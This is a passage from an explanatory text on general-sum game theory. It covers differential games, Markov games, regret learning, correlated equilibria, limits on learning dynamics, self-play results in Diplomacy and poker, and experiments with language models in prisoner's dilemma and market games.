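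The games between pairs don't have to be zero-sum. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, several evaders each choose an exit, and each inspector chooses one exit to check in their own area. An inspector wins 1 for each evader caught, and an evader who escapes wins 1. The players' payoffs always add up to the number of evaders, but the total for one evader and one inspector depends on whether the evader enters that inspector's area. Subtracting the number of evaders from any one player's payoff makes the whole game zero-sum without changing anyone's incentives. Cai and colleagues show that payoffs in such a game can always be redistributed among the pairs so that each pair's total is constant and every player's overall payoff stays the same. They also give a fast test for whether a polymatrix game has a constant total, which checks whether any player can change the total by switching actions.

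Anagnostides and colleagues prove, however, that team games remain PPAD-complete even when every interaction involves only two players. The linear program does not solve a game of two against two, even though all the payoffs add up to zero, because each player's payoff includes the results of interactions between other players. Those terms multiply the other players' probabilities, which makes the constraints nonlinear. Counting only the interactions a player takes part in makes the constraints linear again without changing any incentives, but the payoffs then no longer add up to zero, because teammates both receive the payoff from their interaction with each other.

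## Games played over time

In many disputes, one move changes the situation in which the players make the next. In 1969 Starr and the engineer Y. C. Ho extended the theory of differential games, in which several players control a system that changes over time, beyond the zero-sum case. They considered Nash equilibria, maximin strategies and the efficient outcomes from which negotiators would choose. In a two-player zero-sum game, the same pair of strategies satisfies all three definitions. In a general-sum version of a pursuit problem, Starr and Ho found negotiated solutions that were better for both players than the usual saddle point.

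### One equation or several

A value function V(x, t) gives the cost that remains from state x at time t if everyone follows the solution. In a two-player zero-sum game, one function serves both players, because whatever one still has to pay, the other will collect. It satisfies a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, which balances the cost of the present moment against the change in the remaining cost:

−∂V/∂t = min over u₁ of max over u₂ of [L + (∂V/∂x) f].

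Here u₁ and u₂ are the players' controls, L is the rate at which cost builds up, and f is the rate at which the state changes. Without the zero-sum condition, each player i has a separate cost rate and a separate value function:

−∂Vᵢ/∂t = min over uᵢ of [Lᵢ + (∂Vᵢ/∂x) f], with the other player's control at its equilibrium value.

Each player's equation contains the other's equilibrium control, which depends on the other's value function, so neither equation can be solved alone. Bressan and Priuli report in *Infinite Horizon Noncooperative Differential Games* that there is a general theory of when solutions to a single equation exist and how stable they are, but they knew of no general theorem on existence or uniqueness for the coupled system.

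The equations become manageable in a linear-quadratic game, where the state changes linearly and the costs are quadratic. The value functions are then quadratic too, and their unknown coefficients satisfy Riccati equations. Starr thought this was probably the only non-trivial class of differential games in which all three kinds of solution can easily be computed exactly.

### Holding up a pole

Suppose two people stand beside a heavy pole that leans by an amount x, and each can push on it:

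x′ = 2x + u₁ + u₂.

If nobody pushes, the lean doubles about every 0.35 units of time. In the zero-sum version, Player 1 wants the pole upright and Player 2 wants it to fall. Player 1 minimizes, and Player 2 maximizes, the total over time of

x² + u₁² − 2u₂².

The minus sign means that Player 2's own effort counts against Player 2. If the value function is V = px², the Hamilton–Jacobi equation is

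0 = min over u₁ of max over u₂ of [x² + u₁² − 2u₂² + 2px(2x + u₁ + u₂)].

The best choices are u₁ = −px and u₂ = px/2. Substituting them gives 1 + 4p − p²/2 = 0, so p = 4 ± √18. The lean would grow forever with the minus sign, so p = 4 + √18, or about 8.24. Starting from x = 1, Player 1 can hold the cost to 8.24 whatever Player 2 does. Player 2 can keep it from falling below 8.24, provided Player 1 must eventually bring the pole upright.

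Now suppose that both people want the pole upright but would rather not do the pushing. Each minimizes the total of x² + uᵢ², and the value functions are p₁x² and p₂x². Player i's best push is −pᵢx, and the two conditions are

1 + 4p₁ − p₁² − 2p₁p₂ = 0
1 + 4p₂ − p₂² − 2p₁p₂ = 0.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives (p₁ − p₂)(4 − p₁ − p₂) = 0. Either the players push equally hard or p₁ and p₂ add up to 4, and these cases give three equilibria that keep the pole up.

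| Solution from x = 1 | Player 1's push | Player 2's push | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal effort** | −1.55x | −1.55x | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| **Player 1 does most of the work** | −3.73x | −0.27x | 3.73 | 0.27 |
| **Player 2 does most of the work** | −0.27x | −3.73x | 0.27 | 3.73 |
| **Lowest joint cost (not an equilibrium)** | −2.41x | −2.41x | 1.21 | 1.21 |

A player has little reason to push if they expect the other to do most of the pushing, but has to push hard if they expect no help. As in the stag hunt, the equilibrium strategies are not interchangeable. If both choose the low-effort strategy, the pole falls and both costs are infinite. If both choose the high-effort strategy, each player's cost is 1.37, which is lower than in the equilibrium with equal effort.

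Even then, the players push less than would be best for them jointly. If each pushed −2.41x, each would have a cost of 1.21. But a player who expects the other to push −2.41x can reduce their own cost to 0.67 by pushing only −0.67x, which raises the other's cost to 3.15. If both players do this, the pole falls.

Starr worked through a milder case of the same problem, in which two tenants heat adjoining apartments. Each pays for their own fuel and cares only about their own temperature, but heat leaks through the shared wall. In the symmetric version, a cooperative heating plan costs each tenant 7% less than the equilibrium. If both agree to the plan and then cheat, each expecting the other to comply, both end up worse off than in the equilibrium.

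### The worst case

To find a guarantee, Player 1 would assume that the opponent controls u₂ and wants only to raise Player 1's cost. That cost is the total of x² + u₁², which has no term for the opponent's effort. The opponent can therefore push the pole over however hard Player 1 resists, so no strategy guarantees Player 1 a finite cost.

Suppose instead that the opponent loses r for each unit of squared effort. The condition on p is then

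(1 − 1/r)p² = 1 + 4p.

With r = 2, this is the zero-sum game above, and its value is 8.24. With r = 1.1, the value is about 44, and with r = 1 or less, the game has no finite value. The guarantee therefore depends on r, which has nothing to do with what the real Player 2 wants.

Preparing for an adversary can also raise a player's cost when the other player isn't one. If Player 1 uses the zero-sum strategy, u₁ = −8.24x, against a Player 2 who also wants the pole upright, Player 2's best response is to push very little. Player 1's cost is then 5.45, higher than in any of the three equilibria, and Player 2's is 0.08.

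Starr notes that if every player in a general-sum game uses a maximin strategy, the state follows a path that none of them predicted. A player who watches the state will soon notice this. The player could still assume that the other players are about to attack, and recalculate at every moment on that basis, but Starr calls this "excessively pessimistic".

### How many equilibria there are

The two lopsided equilibria exist only because the pole is hard to hold. If the lean grows at a rate a instead of 2, their coefficients are

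p = a ± √(a² − 1),

which are real and different only if a is greater than 1. Below that rate, equal effort is the only equilibrium in which each player's push is proportional to the lean.

Games with more players can have more equilibria. *Characterization and Computation of Feedback Nash Equilibria* (Cavalagli, Bemporad and Zanon, 2026) studies games with a one-dimensional state in which time moves in steps. With N players, these games have at most 2^N − 1 equilibria with proportional rules, so at most three for two players and 1,023 for ten. If the players are identical, exactly one equilibrium treats them all alike, and it has a formula. The paper also shows that discounting, which gives later costs less weight, can create equilibria in which the state grows forever but the total cost stays finite.

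With a state of more than one dimension, there can be infinitely many equilibria. Suppose the pole can lean in any direction, with the same equation and costs along each axis. Player 1 could do most of the balancing north to south and Player 2 most of it east to west. Because the problem is the same in every direction, the players could divide the balancing along any other pair of perpendicular axes, and each choice is a different equilibrium. *On finite-horizon approximation of an infinite-horizon feedback Nash equilibrium* (2025) uses a rotation of this kind to build infinitely many equilibria for a game with a three-dimensional state.

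A player's push could also depend on the lean in a more complicated way. Bressan and Nguyen (2016), in *Stability of Feedback Solutions for Infinite Horizon Noncooperative Differential Games*, allow any such rule in discounted games with a one-dimensional state. Almost all the linear-quadratic games they cover have either one feedback equilibrium or infinitely many. When there are infinitely many, the players' rules are straight lines in only one of them. Their theorem does not cover the pole game, because a state that grows by itself must be penalized heavily enough relative to its growth rate. For identical players, this requirement also rules out lopsided equilibria.

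Bressan and Priuli studied games in which each player has a cost for their own effort and a cost for the position of the state. They found that if both players want to move the state in the same direction, an equilibrium exists, and it is unique if the slopes of the position costs vary little. If the players want to move it in opposite directions, there may be one equilibrium or infinitely many. In their examples with infinitely many, any movement of the state lowers one player's position cost by exactly as much as it raises the other's, so the games would be zero-sum if effort had no cost.

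A fixed final time can reduce the number of equilibria, because the players can work backwards from the end. *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games* (2025) gives the condition for a unique equilibrium when time moves in steps. The players' rules must solve a set of linear equations at each step, and the game has exactly one feedback equilibrium if those equations have exactly one solution at every step.

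However, this unique equilibrium can depend heavily on what happens at the end. In the pole game with a deadline, the coefficients change with the time remaining, s, according to

dpᵢ/ds = 1 + 4pᵢ − pᵢ² − 2p₁p₂.

If neither player has a final cost, both coefficients start at 0 and approach 1.55 as s grows. However, any difference p₁ − p₂ grows at the proportional rate 4 − p₁ − p₂, which is positive when both are 1.55. If Player 1 cares slightly more than Player 2 about the final lean and the deadline is far enough away, the early play is therefore close to the equilibrium in which Player 1 makes most of the effort. In the zero-sum version, any nonnegative final cost leads to the same coefficient, 8.24, when the deadline is far away.

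### Schedules and reactions

So far, the players have used feedback, or closed-loop, strategies, in which they observe the state and react to it. In an open-loop game, each player fixes a complete schedule of controls in advance and can't revise it. With a single decision-maker and no uncertainty, both approaches give the same result, since the schedule can be worked out from the feedback rule, but in general-sum games the results can differ.

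If both people holding the pole have to commit to schedules, there is a symmetric equilibrium in which each push equals −2.22x along the planned path. Each player's loss is 1.214, barely more than the joint minimum of 1.207 and much less than the 1.55 of the feedback equilibrium with equal effort. Under feedback, a player who eases off can rely on the other to react to the extra lean, but under fixed schedules that player has to correct it alone.

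Starr and Ho (1968), in *On Some Further Properties of Nonzero-Sum Differential Games*, explain the difference by tracing a small disturbance of the state. Under feedback, the other players respond to the disturbance by changing their controls. The effect on player i is, to a first approximation, the sum over the other players j of

(effect of player j's control on player i's cost) × (player j's reaction to the disturbance).

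Under open-loop play, the second factor is zero. In a two-player zero-sum game with feedback, the first factor is zero because the other player has chosen the control that is worst for player i, and at a maximum a small change has no first-order effect. In a general-sum game with feedback, neither factor has to be zero, and player i must take the reactions into account.

*Linear Quadratic Stochastic Two-Person Nonzero-Sum Differential Games* (Sun and Yong, 2018) proves that the two kinds of solution coincide in zero-sum linear-quadratic games, even with random disturbances, as long as both exist. The pole game does not meet this condition. Its open-loop version leads to the same equation, 1 + 4p − p²/2 = 0, but has no solution, because if Player 1 can't depart from a schedule, a slight extra push from Player 2 starts a fall that nobody will correct.

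### Working backwards

The standard way to solve a decision problem in several stages is to solve the last stage first and work backwards, on the principle that the rest of a good plan must itself be a good plan. Starr and Ho tested this principle on small games with two stages. In one of them, working backwards leads to an equilibrium in which each player loses 4. If the players have to commit to both moves at the start, they lose 3 and 2 at the equilibrium. Working backwards never finds this outcome, because it first discards every plan that isn't an equilibrium in the second stage.

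In another of their games, the players face the same table of costs twice. Each player wants a low number.

| Costs in each round | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0, 5 | 4, 4 |
| **1** | 9, 9 | 5, 0 |

Player 1, who chooses the row, always does better with 0, and Player 2's best response is 1, so each pays 4 per round. No other cell is better for both players. Over two rounds the equilibrium costs each player 8, but they could pay only 5 each by both choosing 0 in one round and both choosing 1 in the other. Each would pay 5 in one round and nothing in the other, so the player who pays first must trust the other not to back out in the second round. No such bargain is possible in a zero-sum game, however many rounds it lasts.

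### Games that are almost zero-sum

The best algorithms for a single decision-maker start from a trial path and improve it using the slope and curvature of the value function nearby. Starr tried to extend one of them to general-sum games and failed. Computing the curvature correctly requires the third derivatives of the value functions, which depend on the fourth derivatives, and so on without end. This again happens because one player's control has a first-order effect on another player's cost. That effect vanishes in two-player zero-sum games, so the algorithm works there.

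Starr could still approximate the equilibrium of a game that is close to zero-sum, by splitting the costs into an opposed part J⁻ and a small shared part εJ⁺:

J₁ = J⁻ + εJ⁺, J₂ = −J⁻ + εJ⁺.

The method first solves the zero-sum game with ε = 0. It then makes one backward and one forward pass along the resulting path to correct the controls and costs, leaving errors proportional to ε². To first order, each player's cost changes by ε times the value of J⁺ on the zero-sum path. The players also adjust their controls slightly, but at a saddle point this has no first-order effect on J⁻.

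Suppose we add a penalty of 0.1x² for the lean to both players' costs in the zero-sum pole game. On the zero-sum path from x = 1, the total of x² over time is 0.236, so each player's cost should rise by 0.0236, from 8.2426 to 8.2662 for Player 1 and from −8.2426 to −8.2191 for Player 2. The exact equilibrium costs are 8.2659 and −8.2195. Starr gives similar approximations for games in which the players' goals almost coincide, or in which their systems barely affect one another. All these approximations require a nearby game that we can already solve.

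### Markov games

In a Markov game, play moves between a set of states in separate rounds. The players choose actions simultaneously, and these determine both their payoffs for the round and the probabilities of the next state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes a payoff in the next round worth γ times as much as one now. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that in the two-player zero-sum case every state s has a value v(s). Let r(s, a, b) be Row's payoff for the round when Row takes action a and Column takes action b. The value satisfies

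Q(s, a, b) = r(s, a, b) + γ × (average of v over the possible next states)
v(s) = max over x of min over b of Σ x(a) Q(s, a, b).

The state-action value Q(s, a, b) includes the payoff from the current round and from all later rounds. Each state therefore has a table like those of the one-round games, and minimax solves it.

Michael Littman's minimax-Q, from 1994, learns these tables from play. After each round, the learner moves Q(s, a, b) a little towards the payoff just received plus γ times the minimax value of the next state's table. The estimates converge if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and gradually makes smaller adjustments, because minimax doesn't amplify errors. If every entry in a table is within δ of its correct value, the table's minimax value is too, and discounting reduces this error to at most γδ in the next update.

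In a general-sum game, a small change in one player's payoffs can abruptly change another player's equilibrium payoff. Suppose that Row gets 10 if Column plays Left and 0 if Column plays Right, while Column gets 1 from Left and 1.001 from Right. Column therefore plays Right, so Row gets 0 in equilibrium. Overestimating Column's payoff from Left by 0.002 would raise Row's predicted payoff to 10. The stag hunt has a different problem, since it has three equilibria and the learners could use different ones.

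Nash-Q, which Junling Hu and Michael Wellman proposed in 1998, replaces the minimax value with an equilibrium payoff and keeps a table for every player. Their proof of convergence requires one of two strong conditions: either every table that comes up during learning has an equilibrium that gives all players their highest payoff in the table, or every table has one at which no player is hurt when the others deviate. The players must also always use that equilibrium. The stag hunt meets the first condition, any zero-sum table meets the second, and the battle of the sexes meets neither. Even if the true tables meet a condition, the learners' inaccurate early estimates may not.

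### When the tables don't determine the strategies

In 2005 Martin Zinkevich, Amy Greenwald and Littman showed that even exact state-action values may not determine the equilibrium of a general-sum Markov game. They used games in which only one player has a choice in each state. In the following game of this type, two players share a ball, and whoever has it can keep it or pass it. The discount factor is 1/2.

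| Holder's action | Payoff to Player 1 | Payoff to Player 2 | State-action value for Player 1 | State-action value for Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 keeps** | 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| **Player 1 passes** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Player 2 keeps** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Player 2 passes** | 5 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

Player 1 wants to pass only if Player 2 is likely to pass back, while Player 2 wants to pass only if Player 1 is likely to keep the ball. If neither player ever varies their choice, one of them will want to change. In the only stationary equilibrium, meaning one in which the players' probabilities don't change from round to round, each passes half the time.

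The last two columns give the values at this equilibrium. A player who mixes must get the same value from each action, and Player 1 gets 2 from both keeping and passing, so the table gives no reason to choose one mixture over another. If Player 1's payoff is reduced by 0.5 both when Player 1 passes and when Player 2 keeps, Player 2 passes three-quarters of the time in the new stationary equilibrium, but all eight state-action values stay the same. A learner who knows these values exactly still can't tell which game it is playing or how often to pass. In a zero-sum game, by contrast, the table for a state always determines a maximin strategy.

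Working backwards from a final round doesn't find the stationary equilibrium either. In the first ball game, the best choices repeat in a cycle of four rounds:

1. Player 1 would pass and Player 2 would keep.
2. Both would pass.
3. Player 1 would keep and Player 2 would pass.
4. Both would keep.

If the players repeat this cycle forever, neither can gain by deviating. Zinkevich and colleagues called this a cyclic equilibrium. It requires the players to agree on which round of the cycle they are in.

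### The difficulty of finding equilibria over time

In a one-round game, a coarse correlated equilibrium is easy to compute even when a Nash equilibrium is not. But *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) reviews earlier proofs that finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium of a discounted general-sum Markov game is PPAD-hard. A player who deviates changes both the payoff for the round and the states the players reach later, and the size of the effect depends on what the others do in those states.

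If the strategies may vary from round to round, a polynomial-time algorithm exists, but it relies on random bits that all the players can see. Yorulmaz and colleagues ask what players can achieve without this shared randomness, when each of them learns only from their own results and can't observe the others' strategies or payoffs. Their algorithm gets within roughly

T^(−3/(3H + 1))

of a coarse correlated equilibrium after T plays of a game with H rounds. For a ten-round game, halving the error takes about 1,300 times as many plays. Discounting keeps the number of rounds manageable, because distant rounds hardly matter. With a discount factor of 1/2, everything after the tenth round accounts for less than a thousandth of the total weight. The running time is therefore quasi-polynomial in the accuracy required.

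Yorulmaz and colleagues also prove that, if the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD holds, players who learn independently cannot find an equilibrium in polynomial time when the required error shrinks as the game grows and the equilibrium must be a mixture of a limited number of strategy combinations. This holds for every fixed discount factor. By contrast, independent learning algorithms with proven guarantees already exist for two-player zero-sum Markov games.

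## Self-play and correlated equilibrium

In self-play, an agent trains by playing against copies or past versions of itself. Programs trained this way have beaten top humans at chess, Go and two-player poker. Theory helps explain why, since two sound learning methods that play each other in a two-player zero-sum game approach the minimax solution. In general-sum games, the same methods can reach a solution other than minimax.

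### Regret

A player's regret is the amount by which the best single strategy, played in every round, would have beaten what the player actually did. If Row has played x₁, …, x_T and Column has played y₁, …, y_T, Row's regret is

max over x of [A(x, y₁) + … + A(x, y_T)] − [A(x₁, y₁) + … + A(x_T, y_T)].

A no-regret learner chooses its strategies so that its regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the opponent does. For the usual algorithms, total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the regret per round.

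One such algorithm, regret matching, keeps a running total for each action of how much more the player would have earned by playing it. It then plays the actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. Suppose both players of the running zero-sum game begin by tossing a coin. Row earns 0.25 on average but would have averaged 1 with Top and −0.5 with Bottom, so the totals are 0.75 and −0.75 and Row switches to Top. By the same calculation, Column switches to Right, which beats Top. Row gets −1 where Bottom would have earned 1, so Bottom's total rises by 2 to 1.25. Top's total stays at 0.75, so in the third round Row plays Bottom with probability 1.25/2 = 5/8. The strategies keep changing, but their averages approach the minimax solution.

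Farina (2024), in *Learning in games*, proves this for any pair of no-regret learners. Let x̄ and ȳ be the players' average strategies over the T rounds. A fixed strategy x would have earned Row A(x, ȳ) per round, and likewise for Column, so

After T rounds of play, Row's average regret is max over x of A(x, ȳ) minus Row's average payoff, and Column's average regret is max over y of B(x̄, y) minus Column's average payoff, where x̄ and ȳ are the average strategies of Row and Column.

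Now add the two lines. In a zero-sum game the average payoffs cancel, and the largest B(x̄, y) is the negative of the smallest A(x̄, y), which leaves

(sum of the regrets)/T = max over x of A(x, ȳ) − min over y of A(x̄, y).

The first term on the right is the most Row can get against ȳ, which is at least the value of the game. The second is what x̄ guarantees, which is at most the value. As the regrets shrink, both terms must approach the value, so x̄ and ȳ approach maximin strategies. Neither learner needs to know the other's payoffs, or even that the game is zero-sum.

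The existence of no-regret learners also proves the minimax theorem without linear programming. Let Row learn over many rounds while Column sees Row's strategy before each round and picks the reply that minimizes Row's payoff. Row's average strategy guarantees at least Row's average payoff, because a single reply to the average strategy can't lower Row's payoff more than a separate best reply in each round. Row's average payoff is in turn at least the best Row could have got against Column's average strategy ȳ, minus a regret that shrinks to zero. The most Row can guarantee is therefore no less than the lowest payoff to which Column can hold Row.

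In a general-sum game the average payoffs don't cancel, for the same reason that (Z5) fails. Each of the two lines still holds, and they show that neither player could have gained much by committing to one action in advance. If someone picks a past round at random and advises the players to repeat what they did in it, that advice is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium.

For example, two hunters who both hunt the stag on odd days and hares on even days have no regret. They play each pair of actions as often as they would under the coin-toss advice in the stag hunt, so their average strategies are not a Nash equilibrium.

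### Following advice

Robert Aumann introduced the stronger notion of a correlated equilibrium in 1974. A mediator again gives each player private advice, but now no player can gain by disobeying the advice after hearing it. The game of chicken, with new payoffs, shows what such advice can add.

| Chicken | Swerve | Drive on |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Drive on** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

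In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67. A mediator could instead pick one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and tell each driver only their own move. A driver told to drive on knows that the other will swerve, so obeying gives 7 and disobeying gives 6. A driver told to swerve knows only that the other is equally likely to swerve or to drive on, so swerving gives (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and driving on gives (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both drivers therefore follow the advice, and each has an expected payoff of (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5.

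Each driver's advice has to stay private. If both drivers heard that both were to swerve, each would drive on and they would crash. A signal that everyone sees, such as a traffic light, can only switch the drivers between Nash equilibria, and no mixture of those equilibria gives them more than 14/3 each on average.

Let μ(i, j) be the probability that the mediator advises Row to take action i and Column to take action j. Row obeys if, for every advised action i and every alternative i′,

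Σ μ(i, j) [A(i, j) − A(i′, j)] ≥ 0, summed over j.

Column has matching conditions. The payoffs are known and only the probabilities μ are unknown, so every condition is linear and a linear program can find a μ that satisfies them all. A Nash equilibrium satisfies the same conditions, but it must also have the form μ(i, j) = x(i) y(j), because the players randomize independently. The conditions then contain products of unknowns, which makes the problem hard.

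Because the conditions are linear, any average of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, and if the payoffs are whole numbers, some correlated equilibrium has probabilities that are exact fractions. The program can also find the best correlated equilibrium by a chosen measure, such as total payoff. In chicken, the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff puts probability 1/2 on both drivers swerving and 1/4 on each outcome where only one swerves, so each driver gets 5.25 on average. But the program needs one unknown for every outcome, so a game with twenty players and two actions each needs more than a million unknowns.

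Farina describes the mediator as a trusted device that can recommend actions but not enforce them. A mediator can't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because a prisoner advised to stay silent would always gain by talking. It can't help in a two-player zero-sum game either, because every correlated equilibrium gives the players their minimax payoffs.

Players can approach correlated equilibria through repeated play, without a mediator. Swap regret measures how much a player would have gained by replacing one action with another every time they used it, such as driving on in every round in which they swerved. If every player's swap regret per round shrinks to zero, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria. But the players can't choose which part of the set they approach. In chicken, the set also includes the outcome where Row always drives on and Column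 always swerves, which gives Column a payoff of 2 in every round.

### Limits on learning

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no smooth uncoupled learning rule is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium, even in games that have only one. A rule is uncoupled if each player's adjustments depend on everyone's current strategies and on that player's own payoffs, but not on anyone else's payoffs.

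One of their proofs uses three players in a circle, who each choose heads or tails and try to differ from the next player. A player who succeeds earns 1, and in the only equilibrium everyone chooses heads half the time. If the third player's payoff for succeeding with heads rises slightly above 1, the first player must choose heads a little more often, say 51% of the time, to keep the third player indifferent, while the other two still choose heads half the time. A convergent rule must settle at this new equilibrium. But the first player's own payoffs are the same in both games, so if the rule is uncoupled, it must also leave the first player at 51% in the original game, where the equilibrium is 50%.

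The same goes for the other two players, so nobody corrects their own small errors while the others are at 50%. Hart and Mas-Colell show that some disturbance must then grow. Their proof relies on the fact that a player's equilibrium mixture depends on someone else's payoffs, as the parking driver's mixture depends on the inspector's payoffs. The theorem does not apply to two-player zero-sum games because a player who knows their own payoffs also knows the opponent's.

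Uncoupled rules, in which players don't use each other's payoffs, can converge to correlated equilibria. Hart and Mas-Colell conclude that some coordination is needed either in the equilibrium or in the way the players reach it. Their theorem covers rules that react smoothly to the current state, but their *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that uncoupled players can find Nash equilibria if they experiment at random and remember some past play. If the game has a pure Nash equilibrium, remembering two rounds is enough.

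Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) dropped the restriction on information. They found a two-player game, with three actions per player, for which no continuous rule converges from every starting point to exactly the game's Nash equilibria, even if the rule is designed with full knowledge of the payoffs. The game is degenerate, meaning that it depends on exact ties between payoffs. For approximate equilibria with small enough errors, the result holds for a set of games with positive measure, so a randomly drawn game has some chance of being one of them.

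*Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) shows that convergent rules do exist for every game without such ties. The simplest picks one equilibrium in advance and moves straight towards it from everywhere, stopping if it meets another on the way. It is useless for learning because it requires an equilibrium to be known in advance. If a computer could quickly calculate the direction of such a rule, it could follow the line to an equilibrium, and every problem in PPAD could be solved quickly. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the same is true of every convergent rule. They prove similar results for two other families, but the general case is hard to prove because a rule could be quick to calculate at each point and still take exponentially many steps.

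These theorems rule out guarantees that hold for every game. They don't determine how well self-play works in a particular game, which requires experiments.

### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy allows a nearly controlled comparison because it has a popular two-player version with the same map and rules. Players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. Everyone writes their orders in secret and reveals them together. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if its order exactly matches the attack. The experiments used the "no-press" form of the game, in which players can't talk.

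In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human games. On each turn, DORA considers a limited set of plausible orders for every player, uses regret matching to approximate an equilibrium among them, and plays its own part of that equilibrium. It also trains its estimate of each position's value on the equilibrium payoffs, much as Nash-Q does.

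In the two-player version, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it beforehand. It scored 87%, or 78% after a statistical correction that removes some of the luck. It won all 13 games as Austria and scored well over half as France, the harder side. DORA was still far from the exact minimax solution, because a second agent trained specifically to beat a frozen copy of it won 90.5% of their games.

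The full game has seven players, so the average score is one seventh, or 14.3%. Bakhtin and colleagues put one copy of one agent at a table with six copies of another. The main opponent was SearchBot, which Gray, Lerer and colleagues built from a model trained on 46,148 games between people (*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, 2020). SearchBot had scored 26.6% in 116 anonymous games against humans.

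| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| **DORA** | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| **SearchBot** | DORA | 1.1% |
| **DORA, first run** | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| **DORA, second run** | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

Poor training can't easily explain these scores, since an agent that does well against people scores almost nothing against six DORAs. The two DORA runs give the clearest comparison, because they differ only in the random numbers used in training. In a two-player zero-sum game, two agents that had each learned a minimax solution would be certain to draw on average over both sides, because minimax solutions are interchangeable. Here, each run did badly among copies of the other.

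Bakhtin and colleagues think the runs converged to different equilibria. Two players who join against a third must agree on which of them attacks and which supports. Either arrangement can be stable, but an agent used to one will fail among agents used to the other. The two versions aren't perfectly comparable, because DORA faced people in one and programs in the other, and the seven-player game is much larger.

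Seven-player Diplomacy is zero-sum, but the minimax guarantee does not hold with seven players. If nobody wins outright, each player's score is the square of their number of supply centres, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. The scores always add up to 1, so subtracting a seventh from each makes them add up to zero.

### Training near human play

Self-play rewards conventions that work among copies of the agent. People already have their own conventions, and nothing in self-play steers the agent toward them. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) compare this with language in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, noting that an agent that learned to communicate by self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English.

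Their agent, Diplodocus, trains by self-play with a penalty for departing from a model of human play. Each simulated player maximizes

expected score − λ × (distance from the human model).

The larger λ is, the more closely a player imitates people instead of pursuing its own score. In training, the other players' λ varies, so the agent meets opponents who range from human-like to nearly optimal. In actual games, the agent uses a small λ but still models the other players as human-like.

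The researchers tested Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 human players. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew an agent was present but not which player it was. Four agents played 50 games each.

| Agent | Average score | Rank among 43 participants |
|---|---|---|
| **Diplodocus-High** | 27% | 1 |
| **Diplodocus-Low** | 26% | 3 |
| **BRBot** | 23% | 6 |
| **DORA** | 13% | 32 |

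The ranking uses Elo ratings, which account for opponents' strength, and includes everyone who played at least five games. The standard errors are three or four percentage points, so the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger.

BRBot learned a best response to the model of human play and calculated no equilibrium during training. Its strong result suggests that much of the benefit comes from forecasting the other players well. Starting self-play from human games isn't enough by itself. An agent trained that way drifted away from human play and averaged 15% in a mixed group of programs, while the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 28% and 29%.

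### Six-player poker

Self-play has succeeded in at least one important game with more than two players. In 2019, Pluribus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm that learned by self-play without human data, beat top professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold 'em. The game is zero-sum in chips but, like seven-player Diplomacy, has no minimax guarantee.

Bakhtin and colleagues attribute the success to poker being "highly adversarial". A poker player has few ways to help another and the rules forbid collusion, so an agent needs few conventions. In Diplomacy, by contrast, a player who never cooperates makes little progress. Farina describes the method as learning a correlated equilibrium and then treating each player's part as an independent strategy, in the hope that the result is close to a Nash equilibrium. The method may therefore also succeed in poker because correlation matters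 little in a game with little room for coordination.

These explanations are plausible, but they rest on a comparison of two games that also differ in many other ways. A better test would be to gradually add opportunities for cooperation to poker and see when separately trained agents stop playing well together.

### Language models in mixed-motive games

Language models learn from human writing before they play any game, so they might avoid the poor equilibria that agents trained from scratch often reach. Many of them do cooperate without further training. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), Falcon, Gemma and Qwen models cooperated in nearly every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and Llama cooperated more than people in most rounds. Phi cooperated the least. Keeping the same opponent instead of changing opponents made people cooperate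 more but the models slightly less.

This cooperation depends on the model's prediction of its opponent's play. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) follows a model's reasoning sentence by sentence as it plays against fixed strategies. In one game against an opponent that always cooperated, the model's estimated chance of defecting rose sharply once it identified the opponent's strategy.

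*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) studies a repeated market game in which each agent chooses a quantity and earns a profit of x₁(15 − x₁ − x₂), up to a constant. Their joint profit is highest when each chooses 3.75, while the one-round equilibrium is 5 each. The experimenters made one agent jump to 5.625, the best response to 3.75. The other agent retaliated with 5, then returned to 3.75 after its opponent cut back to 2.5. Cooperation broke down as the last round approached. One agent moved to 4.5 in round 9, and in the final round an agent chose 5.25, the best response to 4.5.

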